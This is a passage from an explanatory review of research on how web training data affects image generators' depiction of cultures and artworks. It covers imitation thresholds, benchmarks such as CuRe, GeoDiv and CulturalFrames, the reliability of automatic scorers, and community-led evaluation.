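Verma and colleagues then listed the artists from fewest images to most and ran a change-detection algorithm, which looks for points where the average score shifts. Suppose seven artists, in this order, score 0.20, 0.22, 0.18, 0.20, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48. With a single average for all seven, the squared errors add up to 0.156. If the algorithm cuts the list after the fourth artist and uses a separate average for each part, the total falls to 0.0016, so it marks a change there. A penalty for each cut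 stops it from cutting the list everywhere. The imitation threshold is the image count at the first change.

### Where the thresholds fall

| Model | Classical artists | Modern artists | Politicians | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 (2022) | 112 | 198 | 234 | 364 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 185 | 241 | 369 | 527 |

Verma and colleagues summarise these results as a range of 200 to 600 images, and conclude that the models cannot imitate anything that appears in fewer than 200 training images. However, three of their four figures for art are below 200, which contradicts this conclusion.

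If 500 captions name a painter and about 60% of their images show the painter's work, the training data contains about 300 images of that work. This is within the overall range and above all four thresholds for art, so all three models should be able to imitate the style to some extent. A painter named in 150 captions would have about 90 images, which is below every threshold.

The model may still reproduce a style imperfectly after the number of images passes the threshold. With Stable Diffusion 1.1, classical artists with few images scored about 0.2, and those with the most scored up to 0.76. The algorithm found a second change in scores at 391 images for this model and at 848 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the painter with 300 images would fall below both. The threshold may also be less sharp than the word suggests, because the algorithm would divide the list somewhere even if scores rose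 steadily with the number of images.

As a check, an art expert rated five generated images for each of 20 styles, half of them from artists below the threshold. The ratings matched the threshold's prediction for 19 of the 20 styles. This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion.

### Three assumptions behind the estimate

The direct way to find a threshold would be to train the same model repeatedly with different numbers of one painter's images. Verma and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $10 million for one painter with 100,000 images, because training Stable Diffusion once cost about $600,000. They instead compared different artists within one trained model, which is valid only under certain assumptions.

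"How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?" assumes that Stable Diffusion would imitate any two artists equally well if it had trained on the same number of images of each artist's work. To test this, the paper compares artists whose image counts differ by less than ten. The average difference in imitation score was −0.0088 for classical artists and −0.0013 for modern ones, which the paper takes as confirmation. But these averages combine positive and negative differences, so large differences could cancel out. If one pair of artists differed by 0.3 and another by −0.3, the average would be zero. Averaging the absolute differences would be a better test.

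They also assume that nothing else affects both the number of images and the imitation score, but fame probably does. A famous painter has more images in LAION, but may also have more accurate captions and a name that appeared often in the text encoder's own training data. The encoder seems to affect the threshold. Versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion share an encoder and have almost identical thresholds for politicians, between 234 and 252, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different encoder and a threshold of 369. The encoder is the most likely explanation for this difference, but version 2.1 was also trained on different data.

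Finally, they assume that every image of a concept teaches the model equally well, but their results count against this. Politicians appeared alone in about twice as many images as celebrities did, and the threshold for politicians was lower. The celebrity Cacee Cobb had 706 images, well above the threshold, but was alone in only six of them, and the model imitated her poorly. Cultural artefacts probably behave the same way, so a headdress in a crowded procession should be harder to learn than one photographed by itself.

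The counts also miss images whose captions don't name the concept. Verma and colleagues searched 100,000 random LAION images for the faces of ten very famous people. The software reported 120 matches, only six of which had captions with the person's name. Verma and colleagues consider the omission small because the other 114 images are about 0.1% of the sample, but they are 95% of the matches. Some of the matches may be mistakes, and a model can hardly learn a name from an image whose caption omits it, so the thresholds may still be roughly right.

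### From named artists to traditions

The artists in the study are mostly Western. Exceptions include the Ghanaian sculptor El Anatsui and the nineteenth-century Javanese painter Raden Saleh, though Saleh trained in Europe and painted in the Romantic style. None of the 800 entries is a tradition without named authors, such as Yoruba carving or Andean weaving, and for several reasons the thresholds may not apply to such traditions.

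A painter's name refers to one person's work, which is usually fairly consistent. "Persian miniature" covers several centuries and many workshops, so 300 images might include only a few from each. But a more uniform tradition might need fewer images than a painter who kept changing style. Captions are also less helpful for anonymous works. A web page about a Monet will nearly always name Monet, but one about a woven bag from Peru may just call it a bag.

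Names with several spellings also make it harder to count an artist's training images. Verma and colleagues found that most of the artists Stable Diffusion seemed able to imitate from very few images also appeared under other names. Wilhelm von Kaulbach had 81 images under that name and another 978 as "Von Kaulbach". Among the celebrities, the actress Thandiwe Newton had 172 images under that name and another 12,177 as "Thandie Newton". Stable Diffusion's text encoder gives the two spellings of her name nearly the same embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so pictures with either spelling help the model with both.

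Names from other scripts can vary much more. The Persian painter Bihzad also appears in English texts as "Behzad" and "Kamal ud-Din Behzad", and Persian texts write his name in Persian script. If 400 images were divided equally among four versions of a name that the encoder treats as unrelated, the model would have only 100 images for each, which is below every threshold in the study.

The measuring tools may also be less reliable outside Western art. The style filter did not distinguish Kitagawa Utamaro's prints from Tsukioka Yoshitoshi's, although their careers were about half a century apart. If the same style model scores the generated images, it could rate a generic Japanese print as a good imitation of either artist.

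*CuRe* (2025) provides more direct evidence, using a benchmark of 300 cultural artefacts, 50 in each of six groups. It counts how often each artefact's name appears in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training captions. People from the artefact's country rated how likely a generated image was to show the named artefact, from 1 to 5. The table gives the rank correlations between the caption counts and the ratings.

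| Model | Food | Celebrations | Fashion | People | Architecture | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| FLUX.1 dev (2024) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Stable Diffusion tends to draw dishes better when they appear in more captions, but there is no such relationship for art. With only 50 artefacts in a group, a correlation below about 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

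Despite the result for art, the number of images may still matter. *CuRe*'s artworks and buildings are mostly individual works, such as a particular fresco, and many hardly appear in the captions. If nearly all of them have too few captions for a model to start learning them, it should draw a fresco with 20 captions no better than one with two. That would fit an imitation threshold quite well. But the test covers individual works, so it provides little evidence about whether a model has learned the style of a region or period.

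The LAION counts predict the ratings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev, whose training data is undisclosed, about as well as they predict those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. *CuRe* infers that the training data of the two newer models is unbalanced in a similar way, which is plausible because most web datasets overlap. The result also suggests that a LAION count partly measures how well known something is on the web, so anything else that comes with being well known could contribute to the correlation.

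*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar pattern in four image generators without relying on names. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down an image's embedding into many visual concepts, and measured how often each concept occurs in natural images. The generators tended to reproduce common concepts at about the right strength but made larger errors on rare ones. However, the network finds these concepts by itself, so they may not correspond to anything people would call a culture.

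### Realistic pictures with little variety

A model can imitate a subject recognisably but produce only one version of it. When Verma and colleagues asked for Samuel L. Jackson, Stable Diffusion drew him only as a middle-aged, bald man with little or no beard, although the training images showed him at various ages and with different hair. To avoid penalising this lack of variety, they based the imitation score on only the ten most similar training images.

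Basu and colleagues compared the diversity of images generated by Stable Diffusion v1.3 (2022) with that of real images from LAION. They used the 20 everyday things whose LAION captions they had assigned to countries, and generated 250 images for each pair of thing and country with prompts such as "photo of a house in Ghana". The LAION images of the same things and countries were on average 2.7 times as diverse, as measured by the Vendi score.

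They also calculated precision and recall from image embeddings. These measures differ from the scores of the same name for their caption-reading method. Around each real image, the software draws a sphere that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the real images. Together, the spheres mark out the region that real images occupy. The software marks out a region for the generated images in the same way.

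precision = generated images inside the real region ÷ all generated images

recall = real images inside the generated region ÷ all real images

High precision means that the generated images look realistic, and high recall means that they cover the range of real ones. Precision can be high while recall is low. For example, if embeddings are single numbers and k is 1, five photographs of cars might be at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and five generated images at 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. The spheres around the photographs have a radius of 2 and together cover −2 to 10, which includes all the generated images, so precision is 100%. The spheres around the generated images have a radius of only 0.1 and together cover 3.7 to 4.3, which includes only the photograph at 4, so recall is 20%.

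Stable Diffusion v1.3 had moderate to high precision and near-zero recall across countries and continents. For instance, it drew mostly old, dilapidated Indian cars, whereas real photographs from India showed a wide range of cars. Basu and colleagues found this problem much less noticeable in its pictures of American cars.

Recall was low even for North America, which has the largest share of located images in LAION, so a shortage of training images can hardly be the main reason for this. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which contained only a thing and a country, while real captions often mention other details. Basu and colleagues allowed for this by using only real images with captions of at most ten tokens (words or parts of words), but they accept that it may still explain some of the difference. Users also normally run Stable Diffusion with guidance, a setting that makes images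 fit the prompt more closely but reduces variety.

The measure may exaggerate the problem. In the car example, the generated images are so similar that their spheres are tiny, so a photograph at 4.5 would count as uncovered even though it is close to all of them. The problem appears less severe under the Vendi score, which does not have this weakness.

### How much of a model's gender bias the data predicts

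Besides how often things appear in a dataset, a model can also learn which things appear together. Girrbach and colleagues tested this with their labels for the people in LAION-400M. From two lists of words for roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "client", they kept those that appeared at least 100 times. For each word, they calculated the share of images with women among those that showed only men or only women. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 (both 2022) generate 100 images per word from prompts such as "a picture of a sailor", and calculated the share of women in those images.

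The two shares had a correlation of 0.80. A straight-line fit explained 64% of the variation between words for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. For CLIP, the researchers measured whether each word's embedding was closer to pictures of women or of men, and the fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation, depending on which pictures they used. They summarise these results as a linear fit explaining 60 to 70% of gender bias. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on other LAION datasets, which the researchers expected to be similar to LAION-400M.

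The 60 to 70% figure measures how well the data predicts the differences between words, not how much of the bias the data causes. It can be high even if the model makes every imbalance worse. Suppose women appear in 20%, 40% and 60% of the training images for three jobs, and in 10%, 20% and 30% of the images the model generates. A straight line fits these points perfectly and explains 100% of the variation, even though the model has halved the share of women in each job.

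The finding is only indirect evidence about culture. Girrbach and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis for race and ethnicity, but their results were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not White. About 28% of the people they detected were labelled White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, and more than half had no clear label. The dataset does contain associations that a model could learn. For example, people labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as expected. But the study could not establish how strongly Stable Diffusion reproduces these associations.

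Stable Diffusion was trained on millions of images of men and women and can draw both, so the gender test measures which it draws more often, but it may be unable to draw a garment that is rare in its training images at all. The gender result is more relevant to prompts that name no country or culture and so leave several possibilities open.

### Changing the data and training again

All of these studies compare things that differ in many ways besides their number of images. To show that the number of images causes a difference, researchers have to change the data and train a new model. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. Their SigLIP models match images with texts, as CLIP does, and cannot draw.

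Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and trained models on all of them, on a random 10 billion and on a random 1 billion. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so those with less data were trained on the same images repeatedly. The researchers then tested whether the models, given a few labelled examples, could identify where photographs of household objects from the Dollar Street collection were taken. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs raised the accuracy of a medium-sized model from 35.9% to 41.7%. On standard tests such as ImageNet, which the researchers describe as Western-centric, the extra data made no significant difference.

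The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest, so each culture's share stayed about the same and only the number of images changed. A type of stove with 30 images among the 10 billion would have about 300 among the 100 billion. A dataset can therefore become more useful for a rare culture without becoming more representative. Most of the improvement, however, was in telling places apart. When the task was to recognise the objects in Dollar Street, the largest model's error rate fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%.

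Wang and colleagues also tested filtering by training three models, each on 5 billion English image-text pairs. The first model's pairs were those CLIP rated as good matches, the second's were selected by the team's own filter, and the third's were random. The CLIP-filtered data gave the best results on the Western-centric tests, but both filtered datasets did worse than the random one on cultural diversity. Since the datasets were the same size, the selection must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence that filters remove cultural knowledge than the pass rates of museum images are, although CLIP measured how well the text fit the image, not how attractive the image was.

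In a third experiment, the researchers raised the share of seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Maori, from 0.8% of the data combined to 1% each. The new model was better at matching images with texts in these languages and did better on the cultural tests, but it did slightly worse in languages that were already common.

A model may also be able to combine things that appear only separately in its training images. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP models on combinations of objects that never appeared together in their training data. How often the individual objects appeared in the data predicted how well the models did. If generators behave similarly, a developer with enough pictures of hanboks and of skateboarding would not need photographs of people skateboarding in a hanbok.

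It is uncertain how far these results apply to image generators. When Wang and colleagues built their models into PaliGemma, a system that writes answers to questions about images, the larger dataset did not consistently improve performance. The MOSS-Image developers retrained a generator but did not test its cultural knowledge.

For less than $10 million, a researcher could test how many images a model needs to learn to draw a cultural artefact. They could train a small generator separately on 50, 100, 200 and 400 pictures of kente cloth, a woven textile from Ghana, and keep the rest of the data the same. The pictures would need accurate captions, and people who know the cloth would have to judge the results. The number of pictures needed to get the patterns right would apply only to training from scratch, since fine-tuning can teach an already trained model a new subject from far fewer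 images.

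## CuRe and other benchmarks of cultural accuracy in generated images

Researchers can also test a model's cultural knowledge through the images it generates, without access to its training data. *CuRe* does this with 300 artefacts from 64 countries. It draws them from Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia, by searching for categories sorted by country. It divides its six groups, which include food and art, into 32 narrower categories, such as dumplings and bridges. The narrower categories make countries easier to compare, since comparing two countries' dumplings is easier than comparing all of Nigerian cooking with all of American cooking.

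### How much a model needs to be told

*CuRe* assumes that an image model needs an artefact's category and country in the prompt only if it doesn't know the artefact by name. The main example is banku, a ball of fermented dough from Ghana. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 dev and Ideogram 2.0 (all 2024) could not draw it properly from its name and country. In the published pictures, the name alone produced a bank, and "banku, from Ghana" produced a man. Food appeared only when the prompt also called banku a type of dumpling, and to a Ghanaian viewer the food looked like a generic dumpling.

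To turn this into a score, the researchers generate pictures from the name alone and from the category alone ("An image of a dumpling"), then calculate the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two sets. Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, score 0.83 and banku scores 0.49. The calculation uses only generated pictures, so it doesn't require real photographs.

A model can score low even when it draws a dish accurately. Banku looks less like a typical dumpling than pierogi do, so even a perfect picture of it would be less similar to pictures of generic dumplings. The score can also be misleadingly high, because a model that drew the same generic dumpling for every name would do very well.

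A second version of the score measures how much the hint helps. If s is the similarity to the generic pictures, then

change = 0.5 + s(name and category) − s(name)

Suppose that adding "a type of dumpling" to the prompt raises the score for pierogi from 0.83 to 0.85 and the score for banku from 0.49 to 0.79. The change scores are 0.52 and 0.80, where lower is better. Scoring the change is fairer for unusual dumplings, since a model that already draws banku correctly doesn't need to change its image when given the hint. But a model that draws the same wrong thing with and without the hint also gets a perfect 0.5.

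### The artworks in CuRe

The art group consists of 50 artworks: busts, frescoes, oil paintings, statues and pottery. It has no calligraphy or masks, and embroidery counts as fashion. With 64 countries and only 50 artworks, the group is too small to compare how well models draw the art of different countries.

The pottery examples show that adding information to a prompt doesn't always help. DALL-E 3 (2023) drew "ceramic diyas", small Indian oil lamps, accurately. Its pictures for "jebena, from Ethiopia", a coffee pot, did not resemble pottery. It also got the details wrong for an amphora by the ancient Greek painter Hermonax, although the prompt gave the category and the country. The comparison slightly favors the diyas over the jebena, because the word "ceramic" specified what the diyas were made of.

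Generated images of ancient objects can have roughly the right form but the wrong details. One image of an ushabti, an Egyptian funerary figurine, received the lowest possible rating. It had the worn surface and mummy shape that raters expected, but it also had a smile and eyes that looked sideways.

People may disagree about art more than about food, because being from a country does not make someone an expert on its art. One Italian rater gave 1 out of 5 to a generated image of a sixteenth-century Italian fresco of two lovers, objecting to the clothes, colours and composition. Another gave it 4 and noted only that the lovers in the original do not touch.

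DALL-E 3's safety filter blocked 21.5% of the art images, compared with about 2% of the food and fashion images. Any average for its art therefore leaves out the blocked images.

### What other benchmarks test

DIG In, which Melissa Hall and colleagues published in 2023, compared generated pictures of everyday objects with real photographs from several regions. The models of that time produced less realistic and less varied pictures for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. The method works only for objects and places that a suitable photo dataset already covers.

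Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, replaced the photographs with questions. They generated 160,000 pictures of ten things, such as houses, cars and stoves, in 16 countries. The models were Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022), 3 Medium and 3.5, and FLUX.1 dev (all 2024). A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), then answered multiple-choice questions about each picture, for example what a house is made of. With H as the entropy of the answers and n as the number of possible answers,

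diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (n − 1)

The result is 0 if every picture has the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British houses were brick. If there were five possible materials and the remaining houses in each country were all made of one other material, Egypt would score about 0.01 and Britain about 0.11.

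Gemini also rated the wealth and upkeep visible in each picture from 1 to 5. It rated the pictures for India, Nigeria and Colombia as poorer and more worn than those for the United States, Britain and Japan. Across the models, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those for the United States showed a paved one.

These figures show what the models tend to generate, but not how far the images depart from reality. Many British houses really are brick, and many Nigerian roads are unpaved. Basu and colleagues treat an even spread from poverty to luxury as the ideal, which measures diversity rather than representativeness. They also don't test whether any cultural artefact looks right.

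*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) did test this, using 50 buildings or landmarks, 50 garments and 50 dishes from each of ten countries. Its benchmark, CultDiff, does not include art. Three people per country compared pictures from Stable Diffusion XL (2023), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1 dev (both 2024) with real photographs. They also rated how well each picture matched its description, from 1 to 5. For FLUX.1 dev, the United States and Britain had the highest average ratings on this second measure. The lowest were 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing, 1.55 for South Korean food and 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture.

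The countries that Bayramli and colleagues class as overrepresented did not always score higher than those they class as underrepresented. China, in the overrepresented group, ranked last in overall similarity in all three categories for Stable Diffusion XL. Azerbaijan, in the underrepresented group, ranked first for architecture with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

The raters may be part of the reason. Each person judged only pictures of their own country, so three strict Chinese raters would make any model look bad at depicting China. *CulturalFrames* found that raters in Asian countries tended to give lower scores on several criteria, including picture quality. The pictures of Asia may have been worse, but people in different countries may also use a rating scale differently. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking everyone to rate a few of the same pictures.

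### What the headline percentages count

*CulturalFrames* tests everyday situations instead of objects. Its 983 prompts cover greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in ten countries. Three people from the relevant country rated each of the 3,637 pictures. A prompt for a Hindu wedding may mention only the couple's vows, but an Indian viewer would also expect a priest and a sacred fire. In the benchmark's terms, the vows are an explicit expectation, and the priest and fire are implicit ones.

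Its abstract reports that models miss cultural expectations 44% of the time. This is the share of individual ratings below 1 on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, so it includes images that one rater found only partly right. The average scores were 0.85 for GPT-Image (2025), 0.79 for Imagen 3 (2024), 0.66 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) and 0.63 for FLUX.1 dev (2024). Together, these figures imply that only about one rating in ten was 0.

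The abstract also gives failure rates of 68% for explicit expectations and 49% for implicit ones. Both are shares of the 44%, and they overlap because some ratings had both problems. About 30% of all ratings involved a missing or poor explicit detail, and about 22% an implicit one. About two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil were about things the prompt had asked for. In Japan and Iran, only about a third were, and most comments were about unstated details such as a missing ritual or the wrong clothes.

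Imagen 3 refused 290 of the prompts, mainly because of its rules about depicting children. The comparison between models uses only the prompts that all four accepted, so it probably covers family life less well than the full set does.

Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, also tested activities, such as dances, games, meals and funerals. Their benchmark, CULTIVate, has 576 of them from 16 countries. Language models first list what a picture of each activity should contain, including the clothing, objects and actions. A vision-language model then lists what the generated picture does contain, and software compares the two lists:

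- Alignment (A) is the share of the expected details that appear in the picture.
- Hallucination (H) is the share of the picture's details that match nothing on the expected list.
- Exaggeration (E) is how much more strongly the picture matches stereotypes of the country than real photographs do.

The overall score is the average of A, 1 − H and 1 − E. For activities in the United States and four Western European countries, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) had A = 0.40, H = 0.46 and E = 0.10, so its overall score was (0.40 + 0.54 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.61.

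Malakouti and colleagues report that alignment is 4–8% higher for the Global North, by which they mean these five countries, than for the other 11. Their published averages differ by 0.04 to 0.06, which is a relative advantage of 12% to 20% because the scores are low. They also report that the overall score has a "27% higher correlation" with people's judgments, but this is the absolute difference between correlations of 0.20 and 0.47, so the correlation more than doubled.

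### How well automatic scores agree with people

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers would like software to replace them. *CuRe* tested whether it could. For each picture, three people from the artefact's country rated how similar it was to four real photographs. The table gives the rank correlations between these ratings and various automatic scores. The sign is reversed for the change score so that a higher number always means better agreement.

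| Automatic score | FLUX.1 dev (2024) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to real photographs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Similarity to generic pictures of the category | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Change when the prompt adds the category | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Match with the artefact's name | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Match with the name, category and country | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
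| Match with "culturally relevant to" the country | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Vendi score | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Rating by Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Asking a model whether a picture is relevant to a country, as an earlier study did, is close to useless. The new scores do much better, but most of the improvement comes from using the artefact's name. Adding the category and country raises the correlation by at most 0.04. The change score, which is closest to the benchmark's central idea, fails completely for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers suggest that this score depends on how well a model has learned which artefacts belong to which region.

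The human ratings are imperfect too, and no automatic score could closely match the inconsistent or mistaken ones. The raters also said how likely they were to find the pictured item in their country, and the automatic scores agreed less well with these answers. When a model drew a fjord for the Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian folk costume, one Norwegian gave the image 1 out of 5 because it showed no clothing, and another gave it 5 because fjords are part of Norway's heritage. Another rater gave a picture of a cowboy hat the lowest mark but wrote that it was accurate, apparently having read the scale backwards.

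A scorer can also overrate an image because it was trained on the same web data as the generator. Suppose most web images with "jebena" in their captions show ordinary teapots. A generator trained on these images will produce a teapot when prompted for a jebena, and a CLIP model trained on them will give the teapot a high score because it has learned the same wrong association. *CuRe* calls this "generative entanglement".

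Some evidence suggests that a scoring model favors image generators trained on the same data. A CLIP model trained on LAION scored Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was also trained on LAION, at 0.240 and FLUX.1 dev at 0.218, although people slightly preferred FLUX's pictures. But SigLIP 2 (2025), which has different training data, also scored Stable Diffusion 1.5 higher, at 0.107 to 0.094, so shared LAION images cannot fully explain its lead.

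Other benchmarks found similar weaknesses. Bayramli and colleagues trained a similarity measure on human ratings, and its correlation with people's judgments of new pictures was only 0.18. They describe this as notably higher than the alternatives, but an older measure, LPIPS, had a correlation of −0.14. LPIPS measures difference, so its correlation should be negative, and the improvement in strength was from 0.14 to 0.18.

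In *CulturalFrames*, the best automatic score had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings of how well a picture fit its prompt, not far below the correlation of 0.38 between two people's ratings. Even when an automatic score matches people's ratings, the reasons for it may differ from theirs. One of the better scorers, which uses GPT-4o (2024), writes an explanation for each score. Four language models compared these explanations with people's objections and rated the overlap at 2.19 out of 5.

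Malakouti and colleagues show why scoring a picture by how well it matches the words can reward mistakes. For "elephant, ant, man", an Indonesian hand game like rock, paper, scissors, a score based on CLIP preferred a picture with elephants in it to a more accurate one. For the activities they tested, the CuRe score had a correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings, so a method that works moderately well for named objects may not work for scenes. Their own score reached 0.47, compared with 0.58 between two people, but GPT-4o reached 0.48 when simply asked the same questions as the raters.

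Using such a model as a judge again raises the problem of shared blind spots. Gemini 2.0 Flash approved a picture of Chuseok, the Korean harvest festival, whose details were Chinese. *CuRe* reports that it made these errors most often for countries such as Nigeria, Ghana and Iran, where a developer would most need a reliable judge. Some researchers instead ask communities to write the criteria for judging pictures.

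### Whether the gap between regions has narrowed

The newest models in these benchmarks, GPT-Image-1, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, are from 2025, so the results may not hold for the image models of late 2026. The table gives the overall scores that Malakouti and colleagues calculated for their two groups of countries.

| Model | Global North | Global South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
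| DALL-E 3 (2023) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2024) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| FLUX.1 dev (2024) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| GPT-Image-1 (2025) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

The 2025 models are mostly better for both the Global North and the Global South, but the difference between the two has hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image does as well for the Global South as the two 2024 models do for the Global North.

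All of these numbers come from the automatic score. People rated pictures only from the Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen models, so nobody has confirmed the scores of DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The lists of expected details could also favour some countries. If the language models listed fewer ways to celebrate a wedding in Nepal than in France, the score would count correct Nepali details as hallucinations. Raters from the countries concerned judged 90% of the listed details correct, and only 26 of 378 reported that something was missing, so bias in the lists probably does not explain the whole difference.

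Human ratings of older models show the same lack of progress. *CuRe* asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how well images showed the right artefact. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), countries that the UN classes as developed scored 0.24 higher than the others. The gap was 0.23 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.22 with FLUX.1 dev (both 2024), too small a change to count as a trend. Overall accuracy also barely improved, from an average of 2.18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.53 for version 3.5 Large, although users of a public ranking site would prefer the newer model's pictures about 93% of the time.

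The gap in stereotyping between pictures of developing and developed countries was smaller with FLUX.1 dev than with Stable Diffusion 1.5. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, raters found pictures of developing countries more stereotypical than those of developed countries (2.02 against 1.65 on a five-point scale). With FLUX.1 dev, the scores were 1.82 and 1.86. About half of the change came from pictures of developed countries becoming more stereotypical.

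The division into two groups also hides which regions score higher. For FLUX.1 dev, artefacts from North America averaged 2.97 for accuracy, while those from Europe, Africa and Asia were almost equal, at 2.26, 2.27 and 2.25. Europe's average may be this low partly because the benchmark includes many obscure European items, such as a local monument in Slovenia, which a model may depict no more accurately than a Ghanaian dish.

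China is another exception. It ranks among the best-depicted countries on the automatic score of Malakouti and colleagues, but the raters of Bayramli and colleagues often put it near the bottom. The two studies used different subjects and mostly different models, so each result could be accurate for the subjects and models tested.

### What the results say about training data

These benchmarks show that models do worse on some cultures, but they can rarely show whether a gap in a dataset caused a bad picture, because most of the tested models have undisclosed training data. A bad picture of banku could result from too few training images of banku, but also from bad captions, a text encoder that fails to represent the word, or later training on people's preferences. Imagen 3 also expands prompts by default, so its results partly reflect the added text.

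The benchmarks' sources also have gaps. *CulturalFrames* and CULTIVate both draw on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they used separate sources. *CuRe* inherits the gaps in Wikimedia, which covers Western art far better than other art. It also excludes a country from any category in which the country has fewer than four images, because real pictures are needed for comparison. This rule removes the artefacts with the fewest pictures online, which models are probably worst at drawing, so the ratings could understate the gap between regions.

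## Judging generated images with the communities they depict

Researchers who build benchmarks usually choose the test themselves and then ask people from each country to rate the results. Others have let the people depicted decide what makes a picture good. These studies are mostly small, but they find failures that a benchmark would miss.

### A survey in 27 countries

In an early survey, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Basu, Babu and Pruthi asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate generated images only on how well they reflected the rater's own surroundings. Each person rated 80 images from 1 to 5. The images showed ten common things, including houses, kitchens, weddings and flags, and came from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4, two 2022 models that newer ones have long since replaced. Half of the images came from underspecified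 prompts, such as "high definition image of a house", and half from prompts that named the rater's country.

The average score was 2.39 when the prompt named no country and 3.49 when it did. Without a country name, only the United States (3.35) and India (3.24) scored above 3, while Japan scored 1.95 and Greece 1.94. Naming the country raised Japan's score by 1.60 points, to 3.55, but raised the American score by only 0.19, to 3.54.

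The scores had no correlation with GDP per person (−0.03) but a fairly strong one with population (0.64). The United States and India have by far the largest populations of the 27 countries and also the highest scores, so these two may account for much of that correlation. Flags probably lowered the averages, because a picture of one country's flag is wrong for everyone else.

The survey also missed many of the countries that web datasets cover worst. The researchers tried to reach residents of 88 countries through two crowdsourcing sites, but received only two responses from Nigeria and none from Egypt or Ethiopia. South Africa was the only African country with enough responses. A low rating also doesn't show what is wrong with a picture.

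### What South Asian participants noticed

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants met online twice, in groups of seven to nine people who knew the same country. They first discussed good and bad portrayals of their culture, then suggested prompts. The researchers ran 120 prompts through four text-to-image models of the time, and at the second meeting participants discussed what was right and wrong in the images.

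Participants expected accuracy where a subject has an established appearance, such as the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore, but did not demand a single correct picture of something as varied as a South Asian family. They found that the models failed to draw some subjects, filled in details from dominant cultures and repeated stereotypes.

A benchmark with photographs of the mosque could detect when a model fails to draw it. The other two failures are harder to count. If a picture of a Bangladeshi wedding showed the customs of a better-known neighbouring country, an outsider might still accept it as South Asian.

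Participants also recognised an outsider's view of their own culture. One from Pakistan wanted to know whether a model would produce an "Orientalist" portrait or something closer to how South Asians portray themselves. Orientalism is a Western tradition of portraying Asia as exotic, passive and backward. A picture can show the right country, clothes and buildings and still be Orientalist, so counting correct details would not reveal the problem. The training data may contribute, since Flickr photographs of Africa often show a similar outsider's view, but the study did not test causes.

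The 36 participants were unrepresentative of South Asia. Seventeen were academic researchers, nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields, and all spoke English. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the group probably reflects mostly urban, upper-class views. The researchers also chose which images to show, so they call the study community-centred rather than participatory.

### Turning a community's knowledge into a rubric

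Discussions like these are hard to repeat for every new model. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, therefore turned them into rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria that someone can apply to any image. They worked with ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Researchers who belonged to these communities chose two objects for each:

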